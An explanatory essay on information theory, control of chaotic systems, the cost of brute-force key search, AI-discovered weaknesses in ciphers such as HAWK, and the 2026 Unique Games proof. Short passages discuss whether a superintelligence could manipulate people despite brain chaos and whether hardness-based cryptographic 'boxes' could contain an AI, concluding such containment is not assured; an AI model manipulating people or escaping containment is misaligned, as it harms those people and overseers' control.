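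A controller could even keep the ball among the three discs. Suppose a camera measures its position to within 0.1 millimetres before each bounce, and a jet of air pushes it back towards the intended path. The bounce magnifies the remaining error to 0.5 millimetres. The camera and jet then reduce it to 0.1 millimetres again, and this cycle can continue indefinitely. To keep the ball on course for 100 bounces without any corrections, someone would have to know its starting position to within about 10⁻⁷² metres, which is far beyond the quantum limit.

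The two methods need the same amount of information. Each bounce makes the range of possible positions five times wider, so the controller must find out which fifth of that range the ball is in. This takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, per bounce and 232 bits for 100 bounces. A forecaster needs all 232 bits at the start, as extra binary digits of the ball's position that no instrument can read. The camera can collect them a few at a time, once the bounces have made the differences in position large enough to see.

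Feedback works only if the controller can act quickly. If it reacts three bounces late, an error of 0.1 millimetres has already grown to 1.25 centimetres. After four bounces the error is more than 6 centimetres, and the ball has probably escaped. Feedback also doesn't help someone who can't touch the ball and has to bet on where it will be after 30 bounces. Heninger's argument therefore limits what an optimiser can forecast much more than what it can control.

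Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain might make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate, because it couldn't always predict their reactions. But a manipulator in a conversation hears each answer before choosing the next remark, so it doesn't have to predict the tenth answer at the start. Heninger and Johnson also say nobody knows how much the brain as a whole magnifies atomic-scale uncertainty.

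### Experiments on controlling chaos

In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a general method for controlling chaos with small adjustments. Many chaotic systems have states they would stay in if nothing disturbed them, much as a pencil could in principle balance on its tip. The controller waits until the system comes close to such a state, then keeps it there with repeated corrections.

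The physicists Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, tested the method in a simulation of the logistic map, a formula that biologists use as a simple model of animal populations:

next x = r × x × (1 − x)

Here x is a number between 0 and 1, and r sets the growth rate. When r is 3.7825, x jumps around without settling. If x landed exactly on 0.7356, it would stay there, but each step multiplies a small deviation from that value by about 1.78 and reverses its direction.

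The controller acts only when x is between 0.725 and 0.745. If x is too high, the controller raises r by seven times the error, and if x is too low, it lowers r by the same multiple. These adjustments change r by at most 2 per cent, but they reduce the error to about 0.42 of its previous size at each step. Touchette and Lloyd switched the controller on at step 50, and x stayed near the target until they switched it off at step 150, when the chaos returned immediately.

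The sensor's accuracy limited how close x could stay to the target. For a sensor that divides the scale into equal intervals, Touchette and Lloyd calculated that the final spread in x had to be at least 1.5 times the width of one interval. The simulated controller came close to this limit. It did noticeably worse with a sensor that added random noise.

The method also works on physical systems. In 1990 William Ditto and colleagues applied it to a thin metal ribbon that bent chaotically in a changing magnetic field, and small adjustments to the field made the ribbon's motion regular. In 1992 Alan Garfinkel and colleagues used electrical pulses to restore a regular beat in rabbit heart tissue after a drug had made it irregular. Later work showed that similar pulses can steady systems that are noisy but not chaotic, so the heart result doesn't prove that the tissue was chaotic.

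Sensitivity to small changes can even help a controller. In the early 1980s NASA sent an ageing satellite past the Moon several times, using small engine burns between passes to make large changes to its path. The satellite reached a comet in 1985, although it didn't have enough fuel to fly there directly.

### Touchette and Lloyd's theorem

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd proved a general limit on what feedback can add. They compare a closed-loop controller, which observes the system before acting, with an open-loop or blind controller, which acts without observing it. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* illustrates the difference with ways of blocking noise. Earplugs work the same way whatever the sound is, while noise-cancelling headphones detect the incoming sound and play an inverted copy of it.

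Let X be the state of the system before the controller acts, X′ its state afterwards, and C the controller's reading, which determines its action. The theorem uses three quantities, all in bits:

- H(X) is the entropy of X, which equals minus the sum of p log₂ p over all possible states, where p is the probability of each state.
- I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system and the reading. It equals H(X) − H(X|C), where H(X|C) is the average entropy left once the controller has its reading.
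- B is the largest fall in entropy that any blind action could cause, starting from any probabilities for the states of X.

The theorem says that

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X;C)

Each bit of information can therefore raise the limit on the fall in entropy by at most one bit.

To prove this, suppose the reading is c. The controller now takes whatever action goes with c. It is in the same position as a blind controller that takes that action on a system with entropy H(X|c). No blind action can lower the entropy by more than B, so

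H(X′|c) ≥ H(X|c) − B

Averaging over all readings gives H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − B. Someone who doesn't know the reading is on average at least as uncertain about the result, so H(X′) is also at least H(X|C) − B. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the theorem.

For example, a switch that is equally likely to be up or down has one bit of entropy. A controller can either flip it or leave it alone. A blind controller can't reduce the entropy, because the switch is still equally likely to be up or down after a flip, so B is zero. A controller that looks first can flip the switch if it is up and leave it alone if it is down. The switch then always ends down, so one bit of information has removed one bit of entropy.

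A less reliable sensor gives less control. If it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, each reading gives 0.53 bits of information, and the switch keeps 0.47 bits of entropy. A sensor that is always wrong works as well as one that is always right, provided the controller knows this and does the opposite of what the reading suggests.

The result changes if the controller can also push the switch down regardless of where it was. B is then one bit, and the controller doesn't need to observe the switch. This action erases the switch's previous position, so it has to release at least the Landauer minimum of heat. Observing the switch only delays this heat release, because the controller has to erase its record of each reading before it can reuse the memory.

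In the pinball example, B is negative. Every bounce adds 2.3 bits of uncertainty about the ball's position, and pushing the ball sideways without looking removes none of it. The controller therefore has to collect at least 2.3 bits per bounce to stop the error from growing. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions related results for repeated feedback and for living cells, where the number of signals limits how steadily a cell can control its molecule counts.

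The theorem sets a maximum that a controller might not reach, since the controller can gather information and then waste it. The theorem also ignores preferences. A switch that is certainly up has the same entropy as one that is certainly down, even if only one of them is the target.

### Bits that are worth more together

*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* uses a guessing game to show that the value of a bit depends on what the controller already knows. A computer picks five binary digits at random. The player, who may be shown some of them first, enters a guess. If the guess matches all five digits, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the digits it picked. The player tries to make the output as predictable as possible.

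| Digits seen | Entropy of the output | Fall in entropy | Theorem's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 bits | 0.06 bits | 1 bit |
| 1 | 4.85 bits | 0.15 bits | 2 bits |
| 2 | 4.64 bits | 0.36 bits | 3 bits |
| 3 | 4.11 bits | 0.89 bits | 4 bits |
| 4 | 2.83 bits | 2.17 bits | 5 bits |
| 5 | 0 bits | 5 bits | 6 bits |

Seeing the first digit lowers the entropy by less than a tenth of a bit, while seeing the fifth lowers it by 2.83 bits. The theorem allows this because it limits the total reduction, not each digit's contribution. The first four digits lower the entropy by much less than the limit allows, so the fifth can lower it by more without the total exceeding the limit.

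B is one bit in this game, although a blind player removes only 0.06 bits of entropy. B is larger because its definition allows any starting probabilities, so the computer could pick 00000 half the time and 11111 the other half. A blind player who always entered 11111 would then get 00000 every time, which removes one bit of entropy.

### Wentworth's question about one bit of observation

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth asked a similar question in *How Many Bits Of Optimization Can One Bit Of Observation Unlock*. He measures optimisation by giving the optimiser a random goal and asking how much an onlooker could learn about that goal from the outcome. An optimiser that can reliably produce whichever of eight outcomes we request scores three bits. This differs from Yudkowsky's optimisation power, which measures how small a target the optimiser hit.

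Wentworth first guessed that each bit of observation could add at most one bit of optimisation, then found a counterexample. Suppose a control panel has a million switches and a 50-bit password. Someone who enters the right password can set the switches in any pattern, which is a million bits of optimisation. Someone who has to guess will be right about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so one guess yields about a billionth of a bit on average. Learning the 50-bit password therefore adds almost a million bits.

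With a one-bit password, a guess is right half the time and is worth about 500,000 bits on average. Seeing the bit adds another 500,000. Observing one bit can't do much more than double the total if both of its values are equally likely, because an optimiser that can't see the bit can guess it and get at least half as many bits as one that can, give or take a bit or two.

This doesn't break Touchette and Lloyd's theorem. Suppose the million switches start in random positions and the aim is to turn them all up. A controller with the 50-bit password can remove a million bits of entropy. The theorem's B covers every possible starting situation, including one where the password is already certain. In that situation a blind controller could enter the password and set every switch without looking at any of them, so B is a million bits and the theorem's limit is 1,000,050. Wentworth makes a different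 comparison, asking how much a blind optimiser could do without knowing the actual password.

The panel also has to exist already. dr s (2023), in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, studied locks in an imaginary world made of a string of bits, whose rules never destroy information. The simplest lock compares two bits and, if they match, swaps two others. One version also needs two spare bits, one set to 0 and the other to 1, and leaves them scrambled. The optimiser has to know which bits the lock acts on, and a full list of their positions takes up more bits than it lets the optimiser control. If the rules are regular, a much shorter description will do, such as "swap the next million pairs". dr s concluded that there is no fixed limit on how much one observed bit can unlock if somebody has prepared the spare bits and the optimiser knows enough about the rules.

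A reader of that post objected that a switch should be credited with only one bit. Suppose a factory has complete plans for two machines, and a lever selects which one it builds. Each machine is an extremely specific arrangement of matter, but the lever only selects one of the two. As with the magic button, most of the credit belongs to whoever set up the factory.

### Growing a crystal and building a pattern

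A quartz crystal is a natural example of a prepared switch. Quartz has left-handed and right-handed forms, which are mirror images. When manufacturers grow it from a seed crystal, the new material copies the seed's form. For the one-cubic-metre wall, the choice of seed is one bit, and it determines where about 8 × 10²⁸ atoms go. A manufacturer who can only choose the form scores one bit on Wentworth's measure, however large the crystal is.

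The manufacturer doesn't have to observe the atoms, because many disordered arrangements in the solution all lead to the same crystal. Freezing water works the same way. Turning a litre of water at 0 °C into ice removes about 1.3 × 10²⁶ bits of entropy, which leave as heat. A freezer's thermostat only has to detect whether the temperature is too high, so even if it checked once a second for a day, it would collect at most 86,400 bits. Nearly all the fall in entropy comes from B, the part that needs no information.

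A machine building a chosen pattern of silicon-28 and silicon-30 has no such help, since the two isotopes fit the crystal almost equally well. Suppose it starts with a wall in which the isotopes are randomly mixed, and can only swap units. Swapping them without measuring them can't reduce the disorder, so B is zero. By the theorem, the machine has to collect about 2.7 × 10²⁸ bits, one for each unit, to be sure of producing the pattern.

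Separating the isotopes first avoids most of this. A gas centrifuge pushes heavier molecules outwards without identifying any of them, and repeated runs can produce nearly pure supplies of each isotope. The builder can then take every unit from the correct supply without checking it. The builder still needs a list describing the pattern, but the theorem doesn't count this information because it's about the target, not the current state of the material. Wentworth's measure does count it, since a builder who could make any pattern on request would score 2.7 × 10²⁸ bits.

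Correcting mistakes also requires observation. If one unit in a thousand has the wrong isotope, inspectors have to collect at least about 0.011 bits per unit to find every error. That is about 3 × 10²⁶ bits for the whole wall, or about a hundredth of the length of the original list. Replacing every unit without looking would not help, because the same machine would again put the wrong isotope in one unit in a thousand.

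## Guessing a secret key

A typical secret key has only 128 random binary digits, far fewer than it takes to describe an isotope pattern. A builder who has the description of an isotope pattern can follow it, whereas the whole difficulty with a key is finding its digits. Cryptographers, who design codes and digital signatures, try to ensure that nobody without the key can do better than guess.

Cipher designers also try to ensure that a nearly correct guess gives no help. If a cipher confirmed each correct binary digit of a 128-digit key separately, 128 tests would be enough to find the whole key. A good cipher reveals no more to someone with one digit wrong than to someone with sixty wrong. The guesser then has to try, on average, half of the 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible keys.

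### One-way functions

Most modern cryptography depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to undo. A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover two well-chosen primes of that size from their product. The widely used RSA system relies on that difficulty.

More exactly, suppose someone picks an input x of n digits at random and reveals only f(x). The function f is one-way if a fast method computes f(x) from x, but for every fast method A that tries to go back, and every fixed power c,

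probability that A finds an input with output f(x) < 1/nᶜ

once n is large enough.

A proof that P ≠ NP would not guarantee that one-way functions exist, because it would concern only the worst case. Cryptography needs problems that are hard on average, for the random inputs that people use as keys. The owner of a key must also be able to create a hard problem together with its answer, or the owner couldn't solve it either. If P = NP, no function would be one-way, because checking a proposed input is easy and a fast method could then always find one that works.

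In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman based a cipher on the NP-hard problem of choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total. Adi Shamir broke it in 1982, because the instances the cipher produced were much easier than the hardest ones. Factoring, by contrast, is probably not NP-hard, so it could turn out to be easy even if P ≠ NP.

In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds that we might live in, as far as anyone can prove.

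| World | What is true there | Cryptography it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or nearly so | Almost none |
| Heuristica | NP problems have hard instances, but typical ones are easy | Almost none |
| Pessiland | Typical instances can be hard, but no function is one-way | Almost none |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | Ciphers with a shared key, and signatures |
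| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption works too | Everything now in use |

Public-key encryption lets strangers communicate secretly without first meeting to agree on a key. Most cryptographers think we live in Cryptomania, but proving that P ≠ NP would rule out only Algorithmica. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks AI has become good at breaking ciphers at an ideal time, while the world is choosing new ones, unless AI undermines every hard problem or we live in Minicrypt.

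### The energy needed to try every key

If a computer erased one bit for each key it tried, 2¹²⁸ guesses at the Landauer bound and room temperature would release about 10¹⁸ joules. That is roughly 1 per cent of the electricity the world uses in a year, so the bound alone doesn't rule out trying every 128-bit key.

Real machines use far more energy. Efficient Bitcoin-mining hardware, which also works by making huge numbers of guesses, uses about 15 trillionths of a joule per guess, or five billion times the Landauer bound. All the world's miners make roughly 10²¹ guesses a second. If they could test keys at the same rate, they would need about 11 billion years to test 2¹²⁸ keys.

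Trying all 2²⁵⁶ possible values of a 256-bit key at 3 kelvin, about the temperature of deep space, would release a theoretical minimum of about 3 × 10⁵⁴ joules. That is tens of billions of times the energy the Sun will give out in its lifetime. Cooling the computer below the temperature of its surroundings would not help, because the refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the colder computer saved.

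But this calculation assumes that each guess erases a bit. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any computation reversibly, so it could test a key, run the test backwards to restore its memory, and move on to the next. Nobody has built a large machine of this kind, and the known designs save energy only by running slowly.

### Grover's quantum search

A quantum computer would need fewer steps. It can hold a combination of all N possible keys, with a number called an amplitude for each. Measuring this combination yields only one key, and each key's probability is the square of its amplitude. At the start every amplitude is 1/√N, so the right key has a probability of 1/N, which is no better than a blind guess.

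Lov Grover found a procedure that raises the amplitude of the right key by about 2/√N at each step, at least at first, so it takes roughly √N steps to bring the amplitude close to 1. A 128-bit key therefore takes about 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸.

As Aaronson explains, Bennett and three colleagues proved in 1994 that a quantum computer needs about √N steps to search N possible keys unless it exploits some structure in the problem. Factoring has such structure, and Peter Shor found a quantum method that exploits it. The method's running time grows only as a power of the number of digits, so a large enough quantum computer would break RSA. Users can preserve the strength of a cipher with no known structure of this kind by doubling the key length.

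Grover's search is also hard to speed up with more machines. A million ordinary computers that split the keys between them finish a million times sooner than one, but a million quantum computers finish only a thousand times sooner, because the number of steps each one needs is still about the square root of the number of keys in its share. At a billion steps a second each, the quantum computers would cut the search for a 128-bit key from nearly 600 years to about seven months.

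### How fast matter can compute

Physics also limits the speed of any computer, whether or not it erases anything. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system whose average energy is E above its ground state takes at least h/4E to change into a state fully distinguishable from its original one, where h is Planck's constant. A computer with one joule of this energy can therefore perform at most about 6 × 10³³ steps a second.

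Seth Lloyd, who co-authored the theorem about feedback, used this limit in 2000 to describe a one-kilogram, one-litre "ultimate laptop". If it could use all the energy in its mass, it would perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second and store about 10³¹ bits. Its contents would be hotter than half a billion degrees and would resemble a nuclear explosion.

| Searcher | Every 128-bit key | Every 256-bit key |
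|---|---|---|
| All Bitcoin miners, at 10²¹ guesses a second | 11 billion years | 4 × 10⁴⁸ years |
| One quantum computer, at a billion Grover steps a second | nearly 600 years | 10²² years |
| Lloyd's laptop, at one operation a guess | under a trillionth of a second | 7 × 10¹⁸ years |

By the same formula, a computer with the mass of the Sun could perform 2²⁵⁶ operations in about a ten-thousandth of a second. If it erased a bit for each guess at 3 kelvin, however, it would need the energy in the mass of 18 million Suns. The two results differ so much because the speed limit allows for a perfectly reversible machine, which would erase nothing. A real machine would make errors, and correcting them means erasing information.

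In 2002 Lloyd estimated that the observable universe could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. The number of possible 400-bit keys is larger than that. Going from 128 bits to 400 adds only 34 bytes to the key, so whoever chooses its length can easily defeat any amount of guessing.

### HAWK and the limits of expert review

None of these bounds protects a cipher whose mathematics contains a shortcut. HAWK, a scheme for producing digital signatures, turned out to have one. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can attach to a message but anyone can check. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that an international team that included its researchers designed HAWK to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review in a NIST competition for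 new standards.

In July 2026 Anthropic published a better attack. An unreleased AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found it in about 60 hours for about $100,000. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the researcher working with the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly advised on how to organise the work.

The attack halves HAWK's effective key strength. For the smallest version, it reduces the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. At a billion steps a second, that cuts the time from nearly 600 years to about five minutes. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, because the work still grows exponentially with key size. Doubling the key size would restore the original strength, but would remove much of the reason for choosing HAWK. HAWK was still a candidate, so it was not yet in use.

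People have found equally serious flaws without AI. SIKE, a candidate in an earlier NIST competition, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop.

Anthropic's model also improved on the best attack against a weakened version of AES, the standard cipher for data protected by a shared key. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the old one, but it has no practical use because it would need about 2¹⁰⁵ encrypted messages. The model kept concluding that there was nothing left to find in such a heavily studied cipher, and it made progress only after a researcher repeatedly told it to look for something new. The search took about a week. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the result was correct, whereas they could check the HAWK attack by running it.

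### The discoveries of late 2026

Many of the ciphers meant to resist quantum computers use lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Structured lattices have a repeating pattern, so they can be described briefly. This makes the cipher more efficient but may also give an attacker something to exploit.

In November 2026 Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for certain problems about structured lattices. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows roughly as n raised to a power proportional to log n, which is much slower than 2ⁿ. When n is 1,000, n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

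Even so, the algorithm doesn't threaten the current standards. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the cryptographers' group CIRG, estimates that using it to break even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. That is more than Lloyd's figure for the universe, and vastly more than the best earlier attacks need. The formula describes what happens as n grows, but the standards keep n at 256 and gain strength in another way. Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026) notes more generally that weakening a hardness assumption doesn't necessarily break a cipher that relies on it. CIRG expects improvements to the algorithm soon, but nobody knows whether they will make it practical.

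Anthropic searched for better attacks on mainstream lattice ciphers and found none that run on ordinary computers. It also found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattice ciphers. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that the unstructured ciphers are secure, and asks AI companies to report which systems resisted attack and how hard the companies tried to break them. Separately, OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has led to slightly faster attacks on structured lattices using ordinary computers.

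A more worrying announcement came on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that both companies had discovered mathematical flaws in part of the cryptography now in use online. The companies say the flaws pose no immediate threat, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice results. Because the companies have not published their methods, outsiders can't tell whether longer keys would fix the problem, as with HAWK, or whether the affected systems are beyond repair.

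Both companies now plan to replace the vulnerable cryptography in their own systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they first intended. The US government is also urging a faster change. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called the AI discoveries and possible advances in quantum computing a "significant threat". In a joint statement with two other government bodies, the agency said that recent advances in AI posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Both descriptions can be true because adversaries are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, so a cipher has to resist every method discovered while its secrets still matter.

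The NSA has reportedly asked the two companies to suspend their cryptography research. They appear to be continuing, according to an AFP report of 6 December in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). In their statement, the companies argue that a pause would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

### Could hard problems contain a superintelligence?

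Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research lab, argues in Pebblebed's *“Intelligence” is not a technical term. Hardness is* that computationally hard problems could hold back even a superintelligence. He points out that "intelligence" has no definition precise enough to prove theorems about, whereas computational hardness does, and that a hardness result covers every possible program, however clever. Cryptographers already use hard problems to keep attackers out, so Adams suggests using them to contain AI in "boxes that no intelligence can escape".

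Adams is right that intelligence doesn't reduce the computation needed to make 2²⁵⁶ guesses, but nobody has proved that an attacker has to guess. He concedes that P ≠ NP is unproved and regards this as a tiny gap in the argument, but cryptography needs the stronger assumption that one-way functions exist. The evidence for that assumption is mainly a long record of failed attacks, nearly all of them by people. HAWK had withstood attacks for two years before it lost half its claimed strength in 60 hours. RSA and AES have withstood decades of study, which is much stronger evidence, but the December statement shows that even cryptography in everyday use can have mathematical flaws that people have missed.

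Existing proofs of hardness fall far short of what a cipher needs. The recent proofs that VP ≠ VNP, for example, show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from an n × n grid of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of n. But Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the proven minimum is less than exponential, while the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps.

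The attack on HAWK still takes exponential time, so a defender of Adams could argue that longer keys would make it impractical. That is a good reason for a large safety margin. But the margin may be too small if designers choose the key length before anyone knows about a shortcut, and it doesn't help if the shortcut removes the exponential growth altogether.

A secret can also be exposed without anyone solving the mathematical problem that protects it. Anthropic notes that the flaws Claude Mythos Preview had earlier found in cryptographic software were errors in the code.

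Adams also expects hard problems that nobody designed to limit an AI, such as planning the shortest route, satisfying a list of logical conditions and packing a bag with the most valuable items it can carry. These are weaker barriers than ciphers because heuristics often solve them, and a near-best answer is often good enough.

The security of the one-time pad, a kind of cipher, doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. The sender shifts each letter of a message along the alphabet by a random amount, and the list of shifts is the key. Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts six scrambled letters. One key turns them into ATTACK, another into DEFEND, and every other string of six letters has a key of its own. Someone who tried all 309 million keys would end up with every possible six-letter message and no clue to which one the sender wrote. Claude Shannon published a proof of this in 1949. Even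 unlimited computing power would not help a superintelligence recover the message, because the information it needs isn't in the scrambled text. The key has to be as long as the message, though, and the sender and receiver must share it in advance and never use it again.

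## Getting close to the best: the Unique Games argument and the proofs of 2026

For most targets a near-best answer is good enough, although a secret key with one wrong digit is useless. Near-best answers are easy to find for some problems, but for others every known fast method guarantees only a fixed fraction of the best. In October 2026 an AI model proved that, for many of these harder problems, no fast method can guarantee a larger fraction unless P = NP.

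### Cameras at street corners

Suppose a town wants to watch all its streets with as few cameras as possible. Each camera sits at a junction and sees every street that meets there. Computer scientists call this problem vertex cover, and it is NP-hard.

A simple method never uses more than twice the smallest possible number of cameras. It picks any street with no camera at either end, puts cameras at both ends, and repeats until no such street is left.

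For example, a town might have six junctions, A to F, and six streets: AB, BC, BD, CE, DE and EF. The method might start with AB and put cameras at A and B, which also cover BC and BD. If it then picks EF from the three uncovered streets, the cameras at E and F cover the rest, for a total of four. The best answer is two cameras, at B and E.

No two of the streets that the method picked, here AB and EF, share a junction, so any arrangement of cameras needs at least one for each picked street. The method uses exactly two for each, so its answer is at most twice the best one. Proving this doesn't require finding the best one.

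In this town the cameras at A and F watch nothing that the others miss, so the town could remove them and reach the optimum. Removing spare cameras doesn't always help. Imagine 100 separate streets running from west to east, with another street from each west end to one hub and from each east end to a second hub. If the method picks the 100 separate streets, it uses 200 cameras, and removing any one of them would leave a street to a hub unwatched. Yet 101 cameras are enough, one at each west end and one at the eastern hub.

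Nobody has found a fast method that guarantees 1.99 times the minimum. Other problems have very different guarantees.

| Problem | What a fast method can guarantee | What is NP-hard to guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Packing the most valuable load into a bag | As close to the best as the user asks | Only the exact best |
| Vertex cover | At most 2 times the minimum | Any fixed ratio below 2 |
| Splitting rivals into two teams | 0.878 of the maximum | Any larger fraction |
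| Meeting the most conditions in 3-SAT | 7/8 of the maximum | Any larger fraction |
| Finding the largest group of mutual friends among n people | Almost nothing | Even 1/n⁰·⁹⁹ of the largest group |

The 3-SAT guarantee is easy to achieve. A condition on three switches fails for only one of their eight settings, so setting the switches at random meets seven eighths of the conditions on average. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing a larger fraction is NP-hard.

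### Splitting rivals with arrows

The third problem in the table, Max-Cut, is the team puzzle from the proof about spin glasses, in which an organiser wants as many pairs of rivals as possible on opposite teams. Random teams separate half the pairs on average, and for decades nobody could guarantee much more. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a method that guarantees 0.878 of the maximum.

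The method first gives each person an arrow instead of a team. All the arrows have the same length and start from the same point, but they can point in any direction in a space with many dimensions. Two rivals whose arrows are at an angle θ score

(1 − cos θ) / 2

which is 1 if the arrows point in opposite directions and 0 if they point the same way. A technique called semidefinite programming quickly finds arrows with almost exactly the highest total score. The method then slices the space in two with a random flat cut through the starting point. People whose arrows lie on the same side form a team.

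The cut separates two rivals with probability θ/180°, where θ is the angle between their arrows. At an angle of about 133.6°, a pair scores 0.845 and ends up on opposite teams with probability 0.742, which is 0.878 times the score. This ratio is higher at every other angle. No split into teams can beat the arrows' total score, because a split is a set of arrows that each point one way or the opposite way. The method therefore separates, on average, at least 0.878 times as many pairs as the best split.

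For example, suppose five people stand in a ring and each is a rival of both neighbours. The best split separates four of the five rival pairs. The best arrows put neighbours 144° apart, for a total score of 4.52. A random cut then separates each pair with probability 0.8, which gives four pairs.

The arrows' score is also an upper limit on what any split could achieve in that particular case. If the score is 1,000 and a heuristic has found a split that separates 990 pairs, that split is within about 1 per cent of the best, regardless of the general guarantee. Eurasia Review urges buyers of planning software to ask for such a limit with every plan, so they know how much the plan might still be improved.

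### Khot's conjecture

In 2002 the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed a single assumption, about a puzzle called Unique Games, that would explain why nobody had beaten such guarantees. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) defines the puzzle on a network where each point needs a label from a fixed list and each link carries a rule that pairs the labels one to one. Once one end of a link has a label, exactly one label at the other end satisfies the rule. The aim is to satisfy as many rules as possible.

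Suppose the labels are the numbers 0 to 4, arranged in a circle so that 0 comes after 4. Three points, A, B and C, each get a label, and the rules are that B is one more than A, C is one more than B, and A is three more than C. Going from A to B to C and back to A adds five, which returns to the starting label, so any label for A lets all three rules be satisfied. If A had to be two more than C instead, the circuit would add four, and no labelling could satisfy more than two of the three rules.

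The puzzle is easy when some labelling satisfies every rule. The solver picks a label for one point, follows the rules to label all the others, and tries a different first label if any rule is broken. This method fails when even the best labelling breaks a few rules, because following any one of those rules can mislabel every point after it.

Khot conjectured that, with a long enough list of labels, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where some labelling satisfies at least 99 per cent of the rules from networks where no labelling satisfies more than 1 per cent. He conjectured the same for any other pair of percentages, however close to 100 and 0.

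In 2004 Khot and three colleagues showed how this would limit Max-Cut. They replaced each point of the network with a block of people, one for every string of R binary digits, where R is the number of labels. Rivals' strings typically differ in about 84.5 per cent of their digits. Splitting a block by a single digit therefore separates 84.5 per cent of the rival pairs, and splitting it by the seventh digit, for example, stands for giving the point label 7. A split that depends a little on many digits, such as one based on whether a string has more 1s than 0s, separates only about 74.2 per cent.

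The rivalries run between the blocks of nearby points, with the digits matched according to the rules. The organiser can get close to 84.5 per cent only by choosing labels that satisfy nearly all the rules. If every labelling breaks nearly all of them, no split does much better than 74.2 per cent, which is 0.878 times the first figure. A fast method that guaranteed more than 0.878 of the best split would therefore tell the two kinds of network apart. The numbers match those of the arrow method because both come from the same worst angle.

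Khot and Oded Regev found a similar argument for vertex cover, with a ratio of 2. In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra extended the approach to every problem of meeting as many small conditions as possible. If the conjecture held, a method much like the one using arrows would give the best possible guarantee for all these problems.

### From doubt to proof

Complexity theorists doubted this conjecture much more than they doubted P ≠ NP. When Khot won a major prize in 2014, Aaronson pointed out in *Subhash Khot's prizewinning research* that Unique Games might be hard without being NP-hard, as factoring probably is. A fast method might also exist. By then researchers had an algorithm that took far fewer than 2ⁿ steps, and it took fewer still when the share of rules that could be satisfied was closer to 100 per cent.

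Opinion changed in 2018, when Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra proved a version of the conjecture in which some labelling satisfies about half the rules instead of nearly all. Boaz Barak, who had expected the conjecture to be false, noted in *Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) that this was the first hardness result in the range where the faster algorithm worked. The proof also showed that finding a vertex cover guaranteed to be less than about 1.41 times the minimum size is NP-hard.

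OpenAI released a proof of the full conjecture on 6 October 2026. The proof gives a fast procedure that turns any 3-SAT instance into a Unique Games network (*What the Machine Invented*, 2026). The labels are strings of binary digits, and each rule flips a fixed set of digits. If some setting of the switches meets all the 3-SAT conditions, some labelling of the network satisfies almost all the rules; otherwise, every labelling breaks almost all of them. The version for the proof checker Lean has 475 files, partly because it also proves the older theorems that the argument needs.

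The main new idea is to hide each label in a longer string. Random noise rarely changes the label read from an honest string, but it disrupts complicated attempts to cheat. The methods of the 2018 proof can handle the simple attempts that remain. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, told Aaronson that the construction was completely new. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and averaged three hours of computing per solution found.

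The result mostly saves algorithm designers effort. Those who think that P ≠ NP no longer need to look for a fast method that guarantees 0.88 for Max-Cut or 1.99 for vertex cover. They can still look for methods that do better on the instances they expect to meet.

### Are human values hard to satisfy, even roughly?

In 2015, 27chaos, a user of the forum LessWrong, argued in *The Unique Games Conjecture and FAI* that the conjecture was bad news for anyone hoping to build a friendly AI, one that reliably acts on human values. The argument was that no AI can satisfy those values completely, because matter and energy are limited, and that the values are also numerous, vague and sometimes contradictory. Making people as happy as possible would then resemble satisfying as many rules as possible in one of Khot's networks, where even an approximate solution may be infeasible to find. 27chaos accepted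 that not every instance is hard and that people could judge an AI with heuristics, but feared that some failures would be too subtle for heuristics to catch.

One commenter answered that a hardness result covers a whole class of problems, and nobody had shown that human values belong to such a class. Even if they did, worst-case hardness would tell us little, because nobody chose our values to make an optimiser's task difficult. That is the main way they differ from a cipher, which people design to be hard to break.

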